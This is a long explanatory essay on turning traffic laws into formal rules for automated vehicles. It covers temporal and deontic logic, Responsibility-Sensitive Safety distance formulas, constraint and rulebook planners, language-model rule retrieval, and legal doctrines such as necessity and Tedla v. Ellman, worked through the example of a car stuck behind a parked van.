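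Fewer than 2% of vehicles can have broken more than one rule, because the violation rates for the separate rules add up to 65.3% and 63.4% of vehicles broke at least one. A network that imitates these recordings learns from drivers nearly two thirds of whom broke a rule within seconds, which is awkward for the training design.

*Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff, 2022), a later paper from the same group, requires a car at a stop sign to stand still, meaning at most 0.1 metres per second, for three seconds within a metre of the line. At two recorded junctions, about 90% of vehicles complied. Most of the others rolled slowly over the line, or stopped on it or just beyond it. At a yellow light, the car must stop only if it can do so without braking harder than 4 m/s². This limit puts a number on the kind of exception that the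 Dutch rule expresses with "reasonably". The formulas leave out pedestrians, cyclists and crossings, and they assume that nothing blocks the car's view, so they don't cover the street with the van.

### Stopping within the distance the car can see

The motorway formula for maximum speed includes a limit that depends on how far the car can see. Maierhofer and colleagues set this limit at 180 km/h for a view of 200 metres, so the posted limit on a motorway is usually lower. Beside a parked van that blocks the car's view, the visibility limit is lower than the posted one.

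As a formula, the Dutch duty to stop within the visible distance, Article 19 of the traffic rules, is:

G(vt + v²/2a ≤ d)

The left side is the stopping distance from the first section, with v now in metres per second, and d is the length of road the car can see is clear. Suppose the reaction time t is 0.5 seconds and the deceleration a is 6 m/s², slightly weaker braking than in the earlier example. At 50 km/h, or 13.9 m/s, the car covers 6.9 metres before the brakes act and 16.1 metres while braking, for a total of about 23 metres.

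If the van leaves only 12 metres of clear view, the highest lawful speed v satisfies 0.5v + v²/12 = 12, which gives v = √153 − 3, or about 9.4 m/s (34 km/h). Article 19 is therefore stricter here than the posted limit of 50 km/h, and because both constraints apply, the planner has to keep to the lower speed. A car that passed the van at 50 km/h and braked for something 12 metres ahead would still reach it at about 41 km/h. On a wet road with braking of only 4 m/s², the highest lawful speed falls to about 29 km/h.

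This calculation assumes the visible road will stay empty. The car needs about two seconds to stop from 34 km/h, and in that time a pedestrian at walking pace covers nearly 3 metres, enough to step from behind the van into the car's path. A more careful definition of "clear" would exclude any part of the road that a hidden person could reach before the car stops. Engineers would then have to assume a speed for that person, and if they assume a sprinting child behind every parked vehicle, the car will drive very slowly down most city streets.

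### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

The best-known set of formulas of this kind comes from industry. In 2017 Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance systems, published Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-Driving Cars*. They wanted to define in advance how a car must drive so that it never causes a collision, even though others may still collide with it. For a car that follows another in the same lane, the minimum distance is:

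d = vρ + ½cρ² + (v + cρ)²/2b − u²/2B

In this formula, v is the speed of the rear car and u the speed of the front car. The response time ρ is how long the rear car takes to start braking, and c is the most it might accelerate in that time. After that, it brakes at b or harder, while B is the hardest the front car could brake. If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero.

The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it brakes, pessimistically assuming that it is accelerating. The third term is its braking distance from the higher speed it has reached by then. The formula subtracts the front car's braking distance because the front car also moves forward while braking.

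Suppose both cars are travelling at 50 km/h. The rear car has a response time of 0.5 seconds, accelerates at up to 2 m/s² during that time, and then brakes at 6 m/s² or more, while the front car brakes at no more than 8 m/s². The four terms are 6.9, 0.25, 18.5 and 12.1 metres, and subtracting the last from the sum of the others gives a minimum distance of about 14 metres. If the rear car's minimum braking is only 4 m/s², the distance rises to about 23 metres. The formula used in the Munich motorway project is similar but leaves out the acceleration, and it gives 11 metres with the first set of values.

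RSS makes "safe distance" calculable, but someone still has to choose the response time and braking values. The distance also depends on an assumption about how hard the car in front will brake, since the rear car cannot inspect its brakes. Maierhofer and colleagues object that the RSS rules have no legal basis because they do not derive from national law. A manufacturer could follow them and still break a country's rule on following distance. The RSS rules may be more useful as evidence of careful design than as a translation of any traffic code.

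### Hard and soft constraints

All the formulas so far begin with "always", but few drivers treat every traffic rule as absolute. In *Implementable Ethics for Autonomous Vehicles* (2015), Stanford engineers J. Christian Gerdes and Sarah Thornton proposed that designers express some duties as constraints and others as weighted costs. Drawing on moral philosophy, they compared constraints to duties that hold whatever the consequences, and costs to the view that one should weigh good and bad outcomes against each other.

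The proposal fits the way many planners work. The planner looks for the path with the lowest total penalty among those that satisfy every hard constraint, such as not hitting the cyclist. A path may violate a soft constraint, but this adds a penalty that the planner weighs against others, such as those for delay and discomfort.

Suppose the planner assigns a penalty of 1 point for each second of waiting behind the van and 90 points for crossing the solid line. If the predicted wait is 30 seconds, the penalty for waiting is 30 points, so the car waits. If the van has broken down and the predicted wait is ten minutes, the penalty for waiting is 600 points, so the car crosses the line once the oncoming lane is free. If the line were a hard constraint, the car would stay behind the van until the van moved.

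A developer who chooses the soft version decides that a minute and a half of delay justifies crossing a solid line, a legal judgement that no legislature has made. The soft version may also be unlawful. In Germany, a Level 4 car needs its technical supervisor's approval to cross, so the line must be a hard constraint until the supervisor approves. A developer who instead gave crossing a finite penalty would be making a decision that the statute reserves for the human supervisor.

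Hard constraints have the opposite problem, since they can leave the planner with no path. Suppose the car is passing the van at 34 km/h and needs 12 metres to stop when a pedestrian appears 8 metres ahead. Braking alone cannot keep the car off the crossing, and steering round her would take it over the line. If both rules are hard, the program finds no acceptable plan just when the car most needs one. Engineers therefore often add "slack", which lets a path violate a constraint by some amount in return for a very large penalty. This turns the hard constraint into a soft one with a large weight, and somebody has to rank the rules to decide which should be broken first. A weight also treats a breach as one more penalty to be traded off against others, which is why logicians distinguish an obligation from a constraint.

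### Language models that look up the rules

Experts need a lot of time to formalise a traffic code by hand, and they have to revise their work whenever the law changes. Researchers have therefore tried to use large language models for part of this work. According to the review *Large Language Models and Their Applications in Roadway Safety and Mobility Enhancement* (2025), some researchers use the models to translate rules into formal logic in advance, while others use them to check decisions during the drive. *TR2MTL* takes the first approach, translating rules into metric temporal logic.

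Jian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving*, concentrate on an earlier step, finding the rules that apply to a given scene. They divided five Chinese legal documents into 310 provisions and drew up 227 labels for features of a traffic scene, such as "T-intersection". A language model then matched each provision to the labels it involves. On the road, the system retrieves a provision only if the scene has every label that the provision requires. If the car's sensors fail to detect a crossing, therefore, the system won't retrieve the duty to give way there.

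An off-the-shelf model found 96% of the correct labels, but only 19% of the labels it assigned were correct. It tended to link any provision that mentioned traffic lights to intersections, because the two usually occur together. Jian and colleagues trained a short additional input for each label. The model then found 95% of the correct labels, and 76% of the labels it assigned were correct. Their method scored 0.80 on F1, which combines these two measures and has a maximum of 1. The best alternative, which searched for passages with a similar meaning, scored 0.51.

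They also had the model write out what a car must and must not do in 896 distinct combinations of road features, drawn from 5,897 recorded Chinese traffic scenarios. They compared its answers with requirements people had derived by hand. The score for matching words was 0.73 for mandatory behaviour and 0.77 for prohibited behaviour, against 0.36 and 0.39 for the best alternatives. These are large improvements, but matching words is a weak test of legal accuracy, because "give way to traffic from the left" and "give way to traffic from the right" share nearly all their words. With this rate of error, the method seems better suited to producing drafts for lawyers to check than to setting hard constraints directly.

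Jian and colleagues also built a monitor that checks a car's driving against the rules in real time. They used it at a national competition in China on 20 automated driving systems, which came from research institutions and were not commercial robotaxis. The cars drove on real roads among simulated road users. More than half of the systems failed to yield properly to others with priority, including emergency vehicles and pedestrians at marked crossings, and 85% made illegal manoeuvres across lane markings, some of them across double solid lines. The organisers had designed the 15 scenarios to provoke violations, so the figures don't show how often such cars break rules in ordinary traffic. Jian and colleagues suggest, plausibly, that the failures to yield occurred because many systems may represent other road users as objects to avoid, without representing who has priority.

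### Do trained planners obey signs?

Standard driving benchmarks measure collisions, progress and comfort, so a planner can score well while ignoring traffic signs. *TrafficSignBench* (Smirnova, Zinkovich and colleagues, 2026) is a simulator test for 34 signs, based on Russian traffic rules and real Moscow street layouts. It has 5,800 scenes, each designed to make the relevant rule matter. In some, the shortest route to the destination leads down a prohibited street. The planner passes a scene only if it obeys the sign and reaches the destination.

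Standard planners passed between 2.9% and 9.0% of the time. They were almost bound to fail, because they had no explicit access to the rules. Smirnova and colleagues got a more informative result by training a planner further. They first added explicit constraints, such as hard braking before a stop line, to eight planners. These drove through 23,200 training scenes, and the researchers selected about 37,000 successful runs as examples. Training on those examples raised the other planner's pass rate from 5.9% to 72.3%. The best planner with explicit constraints reached 80.0%. In Prakken's terms, the researchers regimented one set of planners and used their driving to train another planner.

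The pass rate understates how well the trained planner obeyed signs. It complied in 96.6% of scenes, but in about a quarter of all scenes it obeyed the sign and did not reach its destination. It did worse where a rule depends on other people's movements, complying only about 81% of the time at pedestrian crossings and roundabouts.

Smirnova and colleagues also checked whether the planner was responding to the signs themselves. In 580 scenes, they kept each sign in place but removed the information identifying it. Compliance fell from 90.3% to 28.9%, so the planner had learned to use the signs rather than just becoming more cautious. This partly answers the worry about trained networks, because engineers can test which inputs the lawful behaviour depends on.

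The conditions were easier than on a real street, because the simulator told the planner which signs were present and each scene centred on a single rule. *DriveCombo* (2026) is a benchmark that tests whether a model that processes both images and text can reason about several traffic rules at once. The car behind the van has to consider the speed limit, the solid line, the crossing and the duty to be able to stop within the distance it can see, all at the same time.

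## How does an obligation differ from a constraint?

An obligation still matters after somebody breaks it. Suppose the street with the van meets a side street just beyond the crossing, and traffic is queueing on the far side. Many traffic codes forbid drivers to enter a junction unless they have room to leave it. The car enters anyway, the queue stops moving, and the car blocks the side street. Every available path now starts inside the junction, so if "stay out of the junction" is a hard constraint, no path satisfies it and the planner has nothing to choose. But the car still ought to have stayed out, which is why an officer can issue a ticket, and the breach has created new duties, such as warning other drivers and leaving as soon as there is room.

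Philosophers use the term "contrary-to-duty obligation" for a duty that arises from the breach of another duty. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* gives examples: people who have hurt a friend should apologise, and borrowers who keep a library book too long must pay a fine. The duties to stop, help and report have this form whenever a driver causes a crash by breaking a rule.

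### Necessity implies truth

The temporal formulas for traffic rules, such as G(v ≤ 50), belong to the logic of necessity and possibility, in which whatever is necessary is true. For example, if a statement holds at every moment, it holds now. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2021), in *Algorithmic Ethics*, argue that obligation cannot follow this principle. If it did, "the car ought to stay out of the junction" would imply that the car stays out, and no car could break a rule.

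The logic of necessity also cannot express what should happen after a breach. If an engineer writes the duty as "the car always stays out of the junction", a car in the junction creates a contradiction, and in ordinary logic anything follows from a contradiction. The engineer could then derive both that the car should turn on its hazard lights and that it should reverse into the cyclist.

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas also separate four statements that are easy to confuse. "The car will stop before the junction" may be true only because its battery is about to fail. "The car can stop" describes an ability that it might not use. "The car sees to it that it stops" means that its own choice guarantees the stop, whatever others do. "The car ought to stop" may be true even if the other three are false.

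An engineer could require the hazard lights in temporal logic by adding one formula, G(in junction → hazard lights on), which a monitor can check. But in their earlier paper, *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety* (2020), Shea-Blymyer and Abbas object that a human designer has to build in every such reaction by hand. The extra formula also doesn't mark being in the junction as a breach. It has the same form as G(dark → headlights on), and driving in the dark breaks no rule.

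### Chisholm's puzzle at the junction

Deontic logic is the logic of obligation, permission and prohibition. The Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright founded the modern subject in 1951 by treating obligation as similar to necessity. According to McNamara and Prakken's *Introduction*, a survey of the field, the version now known as standard deontic logic drops the principle that necessity implies truth and puts a weaker one in its place, that whatever is obligatory is permitted. Two of its axioms matter here:

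- K: if O(p → q) and O(p), then O(q).
- D: O(p) and O(¬p) are never both true.

In 1963 Roderick Chisholm described a set of ordinary sentences that this logic cannot handle. In his example, a man ought to help his neighbours and, if he does, ought to tell them he is coming. The same puzzle arises at the junction. Let k mean that the car keeps out and h that its hazard lights are on, and suppose local rules require the lights only when a car is obstructing traffic.

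| Line | Formula | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | O(k) | The car ought to keep out of the junction |
| 2 | O(k → ¬h) | It ought to be that if the car keeps out, its hazard lights are off |
| 3 | ¬k → O(h) | If the car does not keep out, it ought to turn them on |
| 4 | ¬k | The car has not kept out |
| 5 | O(k) → O(¬h) | Line 2 and axiom K |
| 6 | O(¬h) | Lines 1 and 5 |
| 7 | O(h) | Lines 3 and 4 |
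| 8 | ¬(O(h) ∧ O(¬h)) | Axiom D |

Lines 6 and 7 together contradict line 8. The lights ought to be off and ought to be on, although the four sentences at the top seem consistent and any driving instructor would accept them.

The contradiction arises because line 6 derives one duty from another, regardless of what the car has done, while line 7 derives a duty from the facts. In standard deontic logic, O(p) means that p is true in every ideal situation, where nobody breaks a rule. The car is never in the junction in those situations, so they don't show what it should do there.

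Rewriting line 2 or line 3 makes the formulas consistent, but they no longer express separate rules. If line 2 becomes k → O(¬h), it follows from line 4 alone, because ordinary logic counts every "if" statement with a false condition as true. "If the car keeps out, it ought to have its lights on" would also be true for the same reason. If line 3 becomes O(¬k → h), it follows from line 1, and so does O(¬k → the car accelerates).

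One could also drop axiom D and accept that duties conflict, but the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that in this family of logics a single conflict would make everything both obligatory and forbidden. Even without the conflict, lines 1 and 7 imply that the car ought to be outside the junction with its hazard lights on, which no rule requires.

### Adding time or a ranking

At the junction, the duties can be separated by time. Until the car enters, it ought to keep out with its lights off, and once it has entered, it ought to turn them on. This doesn't work when the breach and the new duty occur together. Suppose the car ought not to cross the solid line, but if it crosses, it ought to cross slowly. Crossing slowly implies crossing, and standard deontic logic makes every consequence of an obligation obligatory, so if the car crosses, the logic implies that it ought to cross.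 McNamara and Prakken discuss the same structure in the example of the "gentle murderer", who ought not to kill but ought to kill gently if he does.

Many logicians therefore treat "ought, given that" as a single operator. O(h | ¬k) means that the lights ought to be on given that the car has not kept out. Bengt Hansson and David Lewis explained this operator by ranking possible situations from better to worse. O(q | p) is true if, among the situations where p holds, q holds in all the best ones. A sensible ranking for the junction puts "out, lights off" first, followed by "out, lights on", "in, lights on" and "in, lights off". With this ranking, all of Chisholm's sentences are true together.

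The ranking also prevents a dangerous inference. In standard logic, adding a fact to the condition of a true "if" statement cannot make the statement false. With a ranking, "the car ought to pull over, given a minor collision" may be true while "the car ought to pull over, given a minor collision and a person underneath it" is false, as it was in the Cruise crash. The drawback is that O(h) no longer follows from O(h | ¬k) and ¬k, so the logic describes what ought to happen in the best version of a bad situation but doesn't give a plain instruction to act on.

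### Obligations from undominated choices

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas use a logic that ranks whole futures and takes account of what the car can control. It is called Dominance Act Utilitarianism (DAU), and the philosopher John Horty developed it. DAU represents the future as a branching tree. At each branching point the car chooses an action, and each action leaves several futures open because other road users also make choices. The designer gives every future a value. One action dominates another if its outcomes are at least as good whatever the others do, and the reverse is not true. The definition of obligation is then:

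The car ought to ensure p if and only if K ⊆ |p| for every undominated action K.

K is the set of futures that an action leaves open, and |p| is the set of futures in which p is true. The action guarantees p when K is a subset of |p|. An obligation is whatever all the car's undominated actions guarantee.

Suppose the designer assigns a value of 10 to staying out of the junction with the hazard lights off, 8 to staying out with them on, 4 to entering and then turning them on, and 0 to entering and leaving them off. Before the junction, the car ought to stay out with its lights off, because that option has the highest value. If it enters anyway, only the options worth 4 and 0 remain, so it ought to turn the lights on. These obligations don't contradict each other, and the designer doesn't need a separate rule about hazard lights after a breach. In Shea-Blymyer and Abbas's own example, a car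 behind a slower one ought to stay in its lane, but if it pulls out towards oncoming traffic, it ought to get back within two time steps.

DAU is less good at explaining what the car did wrong. Once the car is in the junction, no action can guarantee that it keeps out, so the obligation to keep out no longer holds. Read literally, the definition even implies that the car now ought to be in the junction, since every available action guarantees that it is. Dropping an impossible duty makes sense to a control engineer, because no controller could fulfil it. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas count this as an advantage, but a police officer would not.

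Some duties can also disappear while the car can still fulfil them. If someone ought to visit a sick relative today or tomorrow and doesn't go today, people normally think they ought to go tomorrow. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas prove that DAU doesn't guarantee this if the agent has acted badly in the meantime. The duty carries over only if the values satisfy an extra condition, which a designer would have to check.

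### What the logic found in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas tested DAU on Mobileye's RSS, which has general rules in ordinary language as well as a distance formula. They formalised four of these rules: not hitting a car from behind, not cutting in recklessly, not taking the right of way, and not having to wait forever for a perfect gap. They set aside two others as too vague, including the one that matters most in the van example, which is to take care where visibility is limited.

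Their work on right of way shows how a reasonable formula can impose the wrong duty. They first wrote that each car ought to ensure that it doesn't proceed unless all the others have yielded. If a car is sliding on a wet road and cannot help proceeding, it can satisfy that formula only by making everyone else yield, so the formula gives it a duty to control the other drivers. The revised version requires a car not to proceed if it has not received the right of way. They also added a duty on the group of cars to give the right of way to one of them, since otherwise they could all wait forever.

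Shea-Blymyer and Abbas's main criticism of RSS is that it makes a car responsible only for avoiding collisions that involve the car itself. But a car that brakes repeatedly for no reason may cause the driver behind to do the same, until a third car hits the second. In Horty's logic, refraining from refraining from an act is equivalent to doing it. They conclude that RSS allows a car to facilitate accidents between others.

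The worry about RSS is reasonable, but the examples are more persuasive than the theorem, whose proof relies on a strong assumption. In the logic, the car "does" something only if its choice guarantees the result. A car that brakes erratically makes a collision behind it more likely but rarely guarantees one, because the other drivers could still keep their distance.

### Checking which obligations a controller has

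They also built a model checker that tests whether a controller *has* a given obligation, as distinct from whether it fulfils it. The user describes the controller as a set of states linked by actions, with a numerical value on each link. For each possible first action, the program calculates the best and worst total value that could follow. It discards any action whose best total is worse than another action's worst, then checks whether all the remaining actions guarantee the required behaviour.

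A published controller for joining and leaving a motorway, when analysed in DAU, could join, could reach the exit within four steps, and had at least one future without a collision. It had an obligation never to collide only in the state where it had given up joining. In other states, another car could hit it whatever it did, and in DAU nobody has a duty to guarantee what they cannot guarantee alone. The controller did not even have an obligation to avoid a collision in the next step.

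Shea-Blymyer and Abbas then modified the model so that the other car usually avoided collisions and the controller could choose whether to yield. When they gave yielding a high value, the controller acquired an obligation not to collide in the next step. When they changed the values so that not yielding was also undominated, the controller lost that obligation and gained permission to drive aggressively. In another test, when they rewarded courteous driving, an ambulance lost its permission to leave the motorway early.

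This helps an engineer find out what a set of weights implies before a car uses it. But DAU can account for legal duty only if somebody first chooses values that reflect the law. If a designer valued saving time more than keeping junctions clear, the car "ought" to block them under DAU. The model checker would confirm that obligation, even though the traffic code prohibits blocking junctions.

### Rules with exceptions in Queensland

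Defeasible deontic logic starts from legal rules rather than values. A defeasible rule supports a conclusion unless a stronger rule defeats it, which suits the many exceptions in traffic codes. *Driving Decision Making of Autonomous Vehicle According to Queensland Overtaking Traffic Rules* (Bhuiyan, Governatori and colleagues, 2023) uses this logic to encode the overtaking rules of Queensland, an Australian state where people drive on the left.

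For example, some long vehicles in Queensland carry a sign telling others not to overtake while they turn. Rule 143(2) forbids drivers to pass such a vehicle on its right when it is turning right and signalling, "unless it is safe to do so". In simplified form, the encoding is:

- sign ∧ turning right ∧ signalling ⇒ forbidden to pass on the right
- sign ∧ turning right ∧ signalling ∧ safe ⇒ permitted to pass on the right

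The permission has priority over the prohibition. If passing is safe, the conditions of both rules are true, and the reasoner draws only the permission's conclusion. Without a priority, the two rules would conflict.

The researchers used a driving simulator that recorded the scene every 0.05 seconds. For one overtaking manoeuvre, they broke the relevant rules into 38 statements that could be true or false, such as "the driver has a clear view of approaching traffic". Hand-written queries determined which statements were true at a given moment, using published formulas for terms such as "safe distance". A reasoning program then applied the rules.

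In this example, the car wanted to pass a long vehicle that was turning right. The facts given to the program for that moment included that the car could overtake safely, but not that it had a clear view of approaching traffic. The program classified overtaking as forbidden, and then as permitted once the clear view was added. This is a sensible default for the street with the van, because the prohibition stays in force until the sensors establish that the view is clear. A car that treats a hidden crossing as empty does the opposite, since it proceeds unless its sensors detect someone.

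Bhuiyan and colleagues tested the method by comparing its verdicts with human judgements of 40 simulated manoeuvres from eight scenarios, each with two clear cases and three borderline ones. The 32 participants, including eight driver trainers, watched videos, decided whether each manoeuvre was legal, and gave reasons if they thought it illegal. Ten participants assessed each manoeuvre. In clear cases, participants agreed with the program 84% of the time on legality and 86% on the reasons. In borderline cases, agreement was about 59% on both.

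Bhuiyan and colleagues consider the results promising, since they expected close to 100% agreement in clear cases and about 50% in borderline ones. But people disagreed with the program in about one in six judgements on clear cases. The study cannot establish who was right, because it compared the program with drivers and trainers, not with court decisions. The researchers also defined "clear" by the program's own thresholds. If the program calculated a safe distance of 10 metres, a gap of 1 or 20 metres made a clear case and one of 9 or 11 a borderline case. People could therefore agree with the program in the clear cases even if its threshold was slightly wrong in law. The method does not yet run in real time.

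The study tested exceptions, which differ from contrary-to-duty obligations. A car that passes the turning vehicle when it is safe breaks no rule, but the car in the junction has broken one. If an engineer encoded "turn on the hazard lights" as a higher-priority exception to "keep out", the program would give the right instruction but would no longer treat entering the junction as a breach.

Defeasible logic can distinguish the two. McNamara and Prakken describe Donald Nute's proposal to apply it to Chisholm's puzzle. One may infer from the car's duty to keep out of the junction that its lights ought to be off, unless there is evidence that it has broken that duty. When the car detects that it is in the junction, it withdraws the inference and concludes that its lights ought to be on.

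### The engineer's reply

An engineer may doubt that a car needs a symbol for "ought", because a planner can produce the behaviour that Chisholm's sentences require using only penalties. Suppose the planner gives the car a penalty of 100 points for entering a junction it cannot clear, 5 for each second it stays there and 20 for having its hazard lights off while inside. The car will keep out if it can. If it gets stuck, it will turn on its hazard lights and leave at the first opportunity.

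Shea-Blymyer and Abbas partly support this reply. They compare designing obligations to reward shaping, in which engineers adjust the rewards that a learning system receives, and they describe DAU informally as the logic of utility maximisation. An agent that always takes an undominated action fulfils all its DAU obligations. But they object that penalties are hard to interpret, because nobody can generally tell from a smaller weight which duty the car has stopped respecting. Their motorway example supports this, since changing a few numbers removed an obligation not to collide. This difficulty is a good reason to analyse the penalties with logic, but not to put the logic inside the planner.

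Logic can also run in a system separate from the planner. *Advising Autonomous Cars about the Rules of the Road* (2022) proposes a system that tells the car which rules apply and leaves the decisions to the car's own software. A manufacturer could use such a system even if the planner's workings are secret or hard to interpret.

However, penalties don't account for the past. Once the car is in the junction, every remaining path includes the 100 points for entering, so they don't affect the comparison. The car behaves as it would if it had been towed there. That is fine for steering, but some duties depend on how the car got into its situation. An officer needs to know whether it broke a rule, and a company may have to report a breach but not a mechanical failure. A total of 145 points isn't enough to establish this, because it could result from blocking a junction or from giving passengers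 a very uncomfortable ride.

A planner could record breaches if engineers added a variable that switches from 0 to 1 when the car enters the junction unlawfully. Deontic logicians have used such a variable for decades. Alan Ross Anderson and Stig Kanger each defined "p is obligatory" as "necessarily, if p is false, a violation has occurred". But a single variable cannot show whether the car blocked a junction or crossed a solid line. A useful record would contain the duty, who owed it and to which person or authority, when it was breached, what is now due, and whether anyone has done it. The party that owed the duty may not be the one that carried out the act. *Formalise Regulations for Autonomous Vehicles with Right-Open Temporal Deontic Defeasible Logic*, by Chan, Li and colleagues, uses a directed obligation to make that distinction, so that a company can be in charge of a manoeuvre that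 its car performs.

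## May the car break one rule to keep another?

A car that waits behind the van to obey the solid line may obstruct traffic, which can also be an offence. Human drivers settle such conflicts every day with little thought, but for a driverless car, somebody has to decide in advance which rule it should break and check whether the law allows it.

### Exceptions, necessity and excuses

The simplest legal answer is to write an exception into the rule itself, so that a driver who uses it breaks no rule. Under Britain's Highway Code, drivers may cross double white lines, even if the nearer line is solid, when they need to pass a stationary vehicle and the road is clear. Many US states similarly let drivers cross the centre line when an obstruction forces them to, as long as they yield to oncoming traffic.

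An exception to one rule does not suspend the others. British drivers may not pass a vehicle that has stopped at a crossing to let a pedestrian cross. The car may therefore go round the van if the van's driver is unloading parcels, but not if the driver is waiting for somebody on the crossing, even though the two situations can look alike from behind.

Legislators also write exceptions inconsistently. The Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, which advise on law reform, give the example of driving on the pavement. Section 34 of the Road Traffic Act 1988 makes an exception for saving life, putting out a fire or a similar emergency. A similar offence in the Highway Act 1835, which applies in England and Wales, has no such exception. An engineer who encodes only the newer act would therefore let the car drive on the pavement in an emergency, which the older act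 prohibits.

The exception may be implicit in Dutch law, because Article 5 can override a detailed rule when following that rule would cause danger or obstruction. A driver stuck behind a broken-down van could therefore argue that crossing the line is lawful, although Prakken calls a similar manoeuvre illegal. The argument is weaker if the van will leave in thirty seconds, and it fails if going round the van would endanger someone on the half-hidden crossing.

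If no exception applies, a driver may still have the general defence of necessity. Prakken's example is a driver who carefully drives through a red light to get a wounded person to hospital. Dutch law permits this if it is necessary to protect a legitimate interest. English courts require more, usually a threat of death or serious injury and a reasonable response to it. In *R v Willer* (1986), the Court of Appeal quashed the reckless driving conviction of a man who had driven onto a pavement to escape a gang of youths.

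The defence of necessity will rarely help the car behind the van. A passenger who is late for work faces no serious threat, and if a passenger is bleeding heavily, the company would have to explain why it could not call an ambulance. The defence is also weaker for drivers who create their own emergency. If the car approaches the crossing too fast and then swerves over the line to avoid a pedestrian, a court may well ask why it was going so fast.

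In a civil claim, a court can excuse someone for breaking a safety statute because obeying it would have been more dangerous. The Court of Appeals of New York did so in *Tedla v. Ellman* (1939). On a Sunday evening in December, Anna Tedla and her brother were pushing baby carriages full of junk along a highway that had no footpath. A statute required pedestrians to keep to the left, facing the traffic. They walked on the right because traffic was heavy on the left and very light on the right. A car hit them from behind, injuring her and killing him. The driver argued that breaking the statute made them negligent.

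The court rejected this argument. It held that the legislature could not have meant pedestrians to follow a rule for their own safety when following it would put them in greater danger. It distinguished the case from *Martin v. Herzog*, in which the buggy had no lights. The lighting statute required a definite safeguard, whereas the rule about walking on the left codified a custom that had always had exceptions.

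Under *Tedla*, a car has a good excuse if someone later sues over its crossing the solid line to give a wobbling cyclist more room, but not if it crossed to save ten minutes, because waiting would have been no more dangerous. The excuse only prevents the breach from counting as negligence, so it would not necessarily cancel a fine.

### Ranking the rules

A planner needs a procedure that gives the right answer in each of these cases. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues describe one that they used at nuTonomy, a developer of self-driving cars, in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019). A rulebook is a set of rules with an order of priority. Each rule is a function that scores every possible outcome, with zero for compliance and higher numbers for worse violations. An outcome includes the movements of the car and everyone else in the scene.

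The choice of measure matters because the designers expect the car to break some rules. For a limit of 45 km/h, a rule could assign 0 to a drive that stays below the limit and 1 to any other. But then a car that has to exceed the limit for a moment would score no worse if it exceeded it for an hour. Censi and colleagues suggest counting the seconds above the limit, or multiplying that number by the largest excess. Suppose one plan spends ten seconds above the limit and peaks at 50 km/h, while another spends five seconds above it and peaks at 60 km/h. The second plan has the lower violation score if only the seconds count (5 against 10), but the first has the lower score if the seconds are multiplied by the largest excess (50 against 75).

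To compare two plans, x and y, the planner looks for rules that x breaks more badly than y does. Plan x is at least as good as y if, for each of those rules, there is a higher-ranked rule that y breaks more badly than x does. When the rules form a single ranked list, the planner finds the highest rule on which the plans differ and prefers the plan that breaks it less badly. The rulebook compares plans without ruling any out, so the planner always has a plan to choose, even if every available plan is bad. A set of hard constraints can rule out every plan.

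Suppose the van has two wheels on the pavement and will stay for ten minutes. The cyclist is going round it too, and the oncoming lane is free. The car can wait, cross the line, or stay on its own side and pass the cyclist with a gap of half a metre. The designer wants a gap of 1.5 metres and ranks the rules in the order shown in the table.

| Rule, highest first | Measure of violation | Wait | Cross the line | Squeeze past |
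|---|---|---|---|---|
| No collision | Energy transferred to people | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Clearance | Centimetres short of 1.5 metres | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Solid line | Seconds over the line | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Progress | Seconds of delay | 600 | 5 | 3 |

None of the plans involves a collision, so they tie on the collision rule. The clearance rule eliminates squeezing past, and the solid-line rule then eliminates crossing, so the car waits. In this strict ranking, the planner reaches the progress rule only if plans are still tied, so no delay, however long, can outweigh even one second over the line. If the van had broken down and nobody came for it, the car would never move. By contrast, the car with weighted penalties in the earlier example crossed the line once the predicted wait exceeded 90 seconds.

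Designers can easily produce such an order by accident, because a stationary car obeys nearly every prohibition in the traffic code. Mobileye similarly told the British law commissions that the safest vehicle "never leaves the garage".

Censi and colleagues avoid the problem in their own example by putting a rule against blocked paths at the top, which makes waiting behind an obstacle the worst option. Below that rule they place lane keeping and clearance, at first without ranking either above the other. This partial order leaves open whether the car should cross the line or squeeze through, and a regulator or developer can decide later by adding a priority.

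Researchers tried both priorities on their research car, a Renault Zoe. When clearance took priority over lane keeping, the planned path crossed the lane boundary and left enough room beside the stationary vehicle. With the order reversed, the path stayed in the lane and passed too close. Putting lane keeping first might be tolerable beside an empty van, but beside a cyclist it would risk an injury to avoid crossing a lane boundary.

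A strict ranking also exaggerates small differences. If the clearance rule ranks above the rule against crossing a solid line, the car will move into the other lane even when staying put would leave a gap of 1.49 metres instead of the required 1.5. Censi and colleagues allow designers to give two rules equal rank and combine them into a weighted sum, which reduces this effect but brings back the problem of choosing weights.

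### An exception or a higher rank?

One way to get the car moving without reordering the rules is to write the British exception into the measure. The solid-line rule then gives a value of zero if the vehicle ahead is stationary, the oncoming lane is clear for the whole manoeuvre, and the car returns to its lane promptly. Crossing now ties with waiting on the first three rules and wins on progress, 5 to 600.

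"Stationary" is difficult to define. A van waiting at a red light is stationary too, and a car that applied the exception literally would drive past the whole queue. The engineer has to exclude vehicles that are waiting for a signal, for other traffic or for someone on the crossing. If the car cannot tell why the van has stopped, it should wait, because overtaking a driver who has stopped for a child is far more dangerous than a delay.

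The other repair adds a duty not to obstruct traffic and raises its rank over time. Suppose this duty ranks below the rule against crossing the solid line for the first 60 seconds and above it afterwards. The car waits for a minute, then compares another nine minutes of obstruction with a few seconds over the line, and crosses. A rulebook's order is fixed, so an engineer would implement this by switching to a second rulebook after 60 seconds.

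If the engineer kept one rulebook and added, above the solid-line rule, a rule that counts only obstruction beyond the first minute, the car would not always wait that minute as intended. If the planner predicted a ten-minute stop, the car would cross at once. Crossing now and crossing after a minute involve the same time over the line and no obstruction beyond the limit, so the progress rule favours crossing now.

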